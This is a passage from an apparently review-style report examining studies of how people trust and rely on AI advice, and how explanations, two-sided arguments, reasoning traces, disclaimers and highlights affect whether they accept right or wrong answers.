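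In a larger study by the same team, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. For some participants, a rule-based program also picked out the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. These explanations were closer to templates than to LLM text. Participants never learned which decisions were right, and they rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 at the end.

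People who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often, but the correlation was only 0.25. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, since someone who ignores the AI will still agree with it whenever both are right. About half the participants decided alone before seeing the advice, so their reliance could also be measured by how often they switched when the AI disagreed. The correlation between trust and switching was also 0.25. Each person made only 15 decisions, so chance had a large effect on both measures, and the true link may be somewhat stronger.

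Spillner and colleagues find no clear paradox in these results. Trust and reliance are related, but each also depends on other things. For example, people who felt they knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much.

The link between explanations and trust also depended on whether people decided alone before seeing the advice. Among those who did, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the advice straight away, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Studies that each used only one of these procedures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations raise trust. Deciding alone first also made people accept more wrong advice, with or without explanations.

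People can also rely heavily on a source they don't trust much. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI but used AI more. One called AI terrible at maths, and another said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The interviews don't show how common this is, but a trust rating may fail to predict behaviour because people also rely on what is available and easy to ask.

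### Explanations without content

If ratings reflected how useful an explanation is, placebic explanations, which give no real information, should be rated poorly. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 Americans who had to choose the best age to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends partly on how long a person will live.

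Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw placebic text, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third also saw a usable reason, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Researchers wrote both kinds of text. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

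| | No explanation | Placebic | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

People who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). It was less certain that they made smaller errors than people with no explanation (p = 0.073), though they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than that group. People who had read placebic explanations did no better than those who had read none.

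The two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much the explanations had helped them understand did not differ significantly (p = 0.091), but the study was too small to show that these ratings were the same.

All three groups rated how well the practice had prepared them. The group given placebic (empty) text was no more satisfied than the group given no explanation (p = 0.61), although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that it would be. The study is good evidence that satisfaction ratings can't be used to tell useful text from empty text, but not that empty text satisfies people more than no explanation.

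Some ratings did track performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), while satisfaction with the assistant had almost no correlation with errors (−0.07). But participants gave these ratings after the test, in which they had seen their error and bonus for every choice, so they may simply have been reporting how well they had done.

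*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found similar results with chess puzzles. Participants given useful explanations scored higher on the test than those given placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than those given no explanation. Satisfaction did not differ between the three groups. The scores are less reliable than those for Social Security because the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

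Neither experiment measured stated trust. Earlier studies that did, summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, had conflicting results. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic and real explanations equally raised trust in a system that recommends healthy choices. Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In the placebic test by Lukassen and colleagues, any text slightly raised confidence, but the judges were LLMs rather than people.

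### Studies that report only trust ratings

A higher trust rating alone doesn't show whether people have become better at recognising right answers, now accept more answers, right and wrong alike, or like the text but will behave as before.

The effect on behaviour may also be small. In the student study by Spillner and colleagues, the correlation and the spread of the scores imply that someone whose trust was one point higher agreed with the AI about 5 percentage points more often, or less than one extra case in 15. The LLM text that Truss and colleagues put under their charts raised trust by 0.26 points, which would mean about one percentage point more agreement if the same relation held. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different questions, and differences between people don't show what happens when one person's trust changes.

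Researchers can learn more from ratings by asking people for the probability that each answer is right. If the answers include enough wrong ones, researchers can compute both calibration error and AUC from the same ratings. Each rating takes a few seconds and doesn't require people to make a decision.

Stated trust is still relevant to whether people will use a system at all. Participants in these experiments had to see the AI's advice, whereas a doctor or a loan officer can choose not to open the software. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that developers need to know how users perceive a system if they want those users to accept it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links trust to use and suggests that a system's apparent transparency encourages people to use it.

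General trust ratings may also reflect a system's average accuracy, even if they don't show which individual answers are correct. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a study in which people reported less trust in a system that made more errors.

The value of greater use depends on how good the system is, and a questionnaire can't show whether people would use it more. Researchers could test this by letting people decide, case by case, whether to consult an AI. Some people would have an accurate AI and others a poor one, each with and without explanations. Explanations would have earned the trust they produced if they increased use of the accurate AI but not the poor one. If they increased use of both, they would be persuading people to consult an AI regardless of its accuracy.

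## Explanations designed to help readers find errors

Most of the LLM explanations in these studies support a single answer, which is little help to readers when that answer is wrong. Researchers have also tried texts that give arguments for both sides, raw reasoning traces, steps that readers can open on request, and warnings. Reading two-sided text instead of one-sided text leads people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

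### Fact-checking with arguments on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people, and half were true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that it has more than 13 moons.

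Participants were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and a fourth saw the same explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no overall verdict. ChatGPT was given the ten paragraphs for every text it wrote, and its verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims.

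People judged 59 percent of the claims correctly without help, 73 percent with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. But accuracy with the explanation depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
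|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

(On a true-or-false question, anyone who is wrong when ChatGPT is wrong has given the same answer as ChatGPT. The last column uses this to work out how much more often people agreed with right verdicts than with wrong ones, even if they never saw the verdicts.)

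When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong.

Showing arguments for both sides removed most of this harm. Readers' accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong rose from 35 to 56 percent, but their accuracy on the claims it got right fell from 87 to 73 percent. The gain and the loss would cancel out if ChatGPT were right 60 percent of the time. It was right more often, so two-sided text lowered overall accuracy by about six points. Some of the difference may come from the lack of a verdict in the two-sided text rather than from the second argument, because only the one-sided group could copy ChatGPT's answer.

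People's comments show that they went with the side that seemed stronger in 42 percent of cases, and in 27 percent they noticed that both texts supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side and gave the right answer twice, which was a strong clue.

When the LLM did generate an argument for the wrong side, the error could be hard to spot. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The supporting text repeated this, while the opposing text gave his rank as fifth. A reader who didn't already know his rank could see that the texts disagreed, but not which one was right.

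When participants caught a wrong verdict after reading a one-sided explanation, they most often did so by noticing that the explanation contradicted the verdict (41 percent of cases). For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in a New York City cemetery. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that inconsistencies can reduce overreliance.

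These texts came from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such claims, leaving readers fewer errors to catch. But it would probably also contradict itself less often, and contradictions were the most useful clue readers had.

Si and colleagues conclude that reading the source paragraphs is still more reliable. That is true for claims the AI gets wrong, but by a similar calculation, the one-sided explanation gives higher overall accuracy than the paragraphs once the AI is right more than about 70 percent of the time. People given both took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people given only the paragraphs, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong. With only 16 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

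### Hard science problems with half the answers wrong

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on people who could not look anything up. The 25 people in each condition judged an AI's answers to eight hard science problems, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Unlike the fact-checkers, everyone saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification, or a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and then reasons it might be wrong.

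The table gives the acceptance rates and the paper's main measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
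| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They describe two-sided text as the only kind that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their own figures don't support this. Text that was only persuasive would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, so people with traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people with two-sided text did. Justifications raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8, so they also helped people tell the two apart.

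The introduction also states that traces and justifications significantly increased false trust over the answer alone, but in the table, false trust is highest with the answer alone. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people with limited knowledge had no basis for judging an answer shown by itself. That seems right, but it implies that the groups who saw traces or justifications got something useful from them.

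The claim fits the data better if it is limited to two-sided text. People who read it accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate 7.3 points lower than with the answer alone. Traces did not help people reject wrong answers, and people who read justifications accepted slightly more of them. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, two-sided text is the best choice in this table, even though people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with traces.

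The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. In both, people accepted fewer answers with two-sided text than with one-sided text, and the drop was larger for wrong answers. In the science experiment, acceptance fell by 11.1 points for wrong answers and 6.3 for right ones, so two-sided text gives higher accuracy than one-sided text only if the AI is right less than about 64 percent of the time. In the fact-checking experiment, that threshold was 60 percent. Palod and colleagues set the AI's accuracy at 50 percent, which favours two-sided text.

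If the AI were right nine times in ten and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge 66 percent of answers correctly with two-sided text, 71 percent with a justification, 72 percent with a trace and 59 percent with the answer alone. False trust would be between 7 and 9 percent in every condition, because it depends heavily on how many answers are wrong.

### How certain the ranking is

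Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgments, four from each of about 25 people, so its margin of error is roughly ten points in either direction. Discrimination is the difference between two of these rates, so comparing it across two conditions combines the errors of four rates. Two-sided text had 14.6 points more discrimination than the answer alone, with a margin of error of about 20 points by a rough calculation. The data are therefore compatible with either a large benefit or none. The true margin could be wider, because four judgments by one person are not fully independent.

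The differences among the four kinds of text are smaller than the gap between two-sided text and the answer alone, so the ranking of the four could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. In this model, people were significantly more accurate with two-sided text than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and significantly more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a justification than when it came with two-sided text (p = 0.017). Two-sided text and traces did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.933) or in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.139).

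The two significant results need confirmation, because simpler comparisons in the same appendix don't reach significance. For example, two-sided text improves accuracy over the answer alone by 7.3 points, with a plausible range from −2.6 to 17.0. The statistical model's margins of error also look too small. A margin as small as the one it gives for that comparison would normally require about 350 judgments per condition, but each condition had about 200.

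The answer-only group may also have done unusually badly. Those who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80 percent of the time. On the other problems, the answer-only group was right about 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. If that low score was partly bad luck, comparisons with this group overstate how useful every kind of text is.

People who said they knew the answer were less accurate with two-sided text (62 percent) than with the answer alone (80 percent). A list of possible objections might make people doubt something they know, though this subgroup is small.

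Two-sided text could also be twice as long as a justification, with up to 250 words for each side. Its effect could therefore come partly from its extra length. A 500-word justification would be a fairer comparison.

### What the case against an answer contains

One problem in the science experiment was to evaluate an integral, and the AI solved it correctly. The case for its answer went through the standard method and reached the same result. The case against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of one half, but did not identify any in the AI's solution.

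A careful reader could take this as a sign that the answer was right, but a less careful one might see two paragraphs of similar length and conclude that the answer was uncertain. This could explain why people accepted fewer right answers with two-sided text than with a justification.

Prompting the LLM for reasons against every answer caused part of the problem. An LLM could instead give only the objections it finds after checking the solution, and say so if it finds none. That would make the second half more informative, but an LLM that missed its own error would then falsely reassure the reader.

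The LSAT explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* avoid this difficulty by discussing every answer option. They helped people with both right and wrong answers, but discussing every option only works when there are a few definite alternatives, which an open question doesn't have.

### Which texts readers called helpful

After judging each answer, participants in the science experiment said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. The texts ranked quite differently on this question than on discrimination.

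| Text | Called helpful | Accuracy when called helpful | Accuracy when called unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided text | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% |

People were less likely to call a trace helpful than to call two-sided text helpful (model odds ratio 0.41, p < 0.001). This difference is much more certain than any of the differences in accuracy.

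Participants who saw traces made better judgments when they found the trace unhelpful. They accepted 87 percent of answers whose traces they called helpful and 36 percent of the others. They may have called a trace helpful partly because it convinced them. They also rated the trace's helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so those who had rejected an answer may have been less willing to call its trace helpful.

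People's dislike of a trace may also have been a sign that its answer was wrong. Working back from the published percentages, about 56 percent of the traces they called unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with about 45 percent of those they called helpful. The model did not write its traces to persuade anyone, so a trace from a failed attempt may read worse than one from a successful attempt. The justifications would hide such signs of failure, because a separate model wrote them with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. This explanation is speculative, and the difference rests on about 200 judgments.

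### Errors inside the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people could find mistakes in a model's reasoning, as distinct from judging whether its final answer was right. The study inserted errors into chains of reasoning and asked people whether they noticed a flaw, how far they agreed with the model's verdict and how much they trusted it. People who agreed more and trusted more tended to detect fewer errors. The paper concludes that trust ratings mainly reflect whether people agree with the verdict, not whether the reasoning is sound.

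This is a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction. People who agree with a verdict may check the reasoning less carefully, but people who spot an error also have good reason to trust the model less. Participants especially struggled to notice steps that the researchers had left out, possibly because people fill in missing steps without realising it, as they do in everyday conversation.

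Reasoning can also be rewritten to make it easier to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment comparing standard step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3.3 70B with a version designed for users. Participants who think an answer is wrong give feedback at the step where they noticed the error. This is a stricter test than asking whether the answer is right, because people can reject a wrong answer on a hunch but can't easily locate the error that way.

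### Explanations on request

People may not want to read a long explanation every time. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) compared automatic explanations with explanations on request among 96 people using an LLM assistant to analyse data. Explanations on request reduced "extraneous cognitive load", the mental effort caused by how information is presented rather than by the task itself. Lower load was associated with higher trust and better performance.

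This indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct improvement in performance, and it depends on how the researchers measured effort. Sirbu's master's thesis, *The Role of Automatic Versus User-Invoked Explanations in Enhancing User Trust* (2024), reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same two conditions and number of participants. It found no difference in cognitive effort and concluded that both kinds of explanation demand little. The benefit of explanations on request is therefore uncertain.

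Explanations shown only on request are less useful for finding errors, because people are most likely to ask for one when they already doubt the answer. Overreliance happens when they don't doubt it. A test of this design would need to record how often people open the explanations for wrong answers that look right.

In *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026) combined the two approaches in an assistant that answers questions about government data. It automatically lists the steps it took, and users can open each step for details. The first step shows which datasets the assistant found, the second shows which tables it inspected, and the third describes the database query in plain language and gives the result. An earlier version showed the raw database code, and civil servants in a focus group said this made it look like an "expert tool".

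These steps are easier to check than a reasoning trace because they describe operations that the software carried out. In 150 test runs, the assistant answered 80 percent of questions correctly. Its mistakes included leaving out a filter and taking the largest value instead of the total. Someone who asked for a county's total spending could notice from an accurate description of the query that it took the largest value, even without knowing the right figure.

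In an experiment with 223 Texans, people whose assistant gave the steps interpreted the data and found information more effectively than people whose assistant gave none. People who also had a catalogue of the raw datasets found the information less clear and complete. The steps also raised trust in government by making it seem more transparent. These results don't show whether the steps help people notice when the assistant is wrong. Everyone with explanations had both the automatic list and the details on request, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

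### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers

A designer can change how people approach an explanation without rewriting it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to do this with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice about equally often on the LSAT questions.

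A control group saw the usual advice, an answer with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third group saw red and pink highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out themselves.

The table covers LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

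| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced the share of people who switched to wrong advice. Highlights and unstated answers also seem to have made people accept less right advice, although those drops were not significant. Only the disclaimer increased acceptance of right advice. Bo and colleagues measure both effects together with the ratio of the first column to the second, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

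It would be surprising if a fixed sentence did this, because it appeared with every piece of advice and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. It might have prompted people to check more carefully, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, and only this one was significant. Their tests also appear to be one-sided, since two identical rates have a p-value of 0.5. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups, and no change improved the ratio in the jar task. They also say that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

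The other changes had clearer drawbacks. For the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation from the advice. The share of people who moved their estimate at all toward the advice fell from 91 to 67 percent when the advice was good and from 85 to 57 percent when it was bad. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. People also took nearly twice as long over the advice as the control group did, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

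Highlights also slowed people down and made them rate the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less likely to increase their confidence. One problem is that a low probability for a word doesn't mean the claim is doubtful, since the model may have had several good ways to phrase it. Participants knew that red meant "uncertain" but not how the researchers had chosen which words to highlight.

Across all groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one (p = 0.02). The disclaimer group was the only one whose confidence rose significantly less after adopting wrong advice than after adopting right advice (p = 0.04).

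When the advice is usually right, extra caution can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose people disagree with an AI on 100 questions and its advice is right on 90 of them. At the rates in the table, highlights would prevent about two switches to wrong advice and about 13 switches to right advice.
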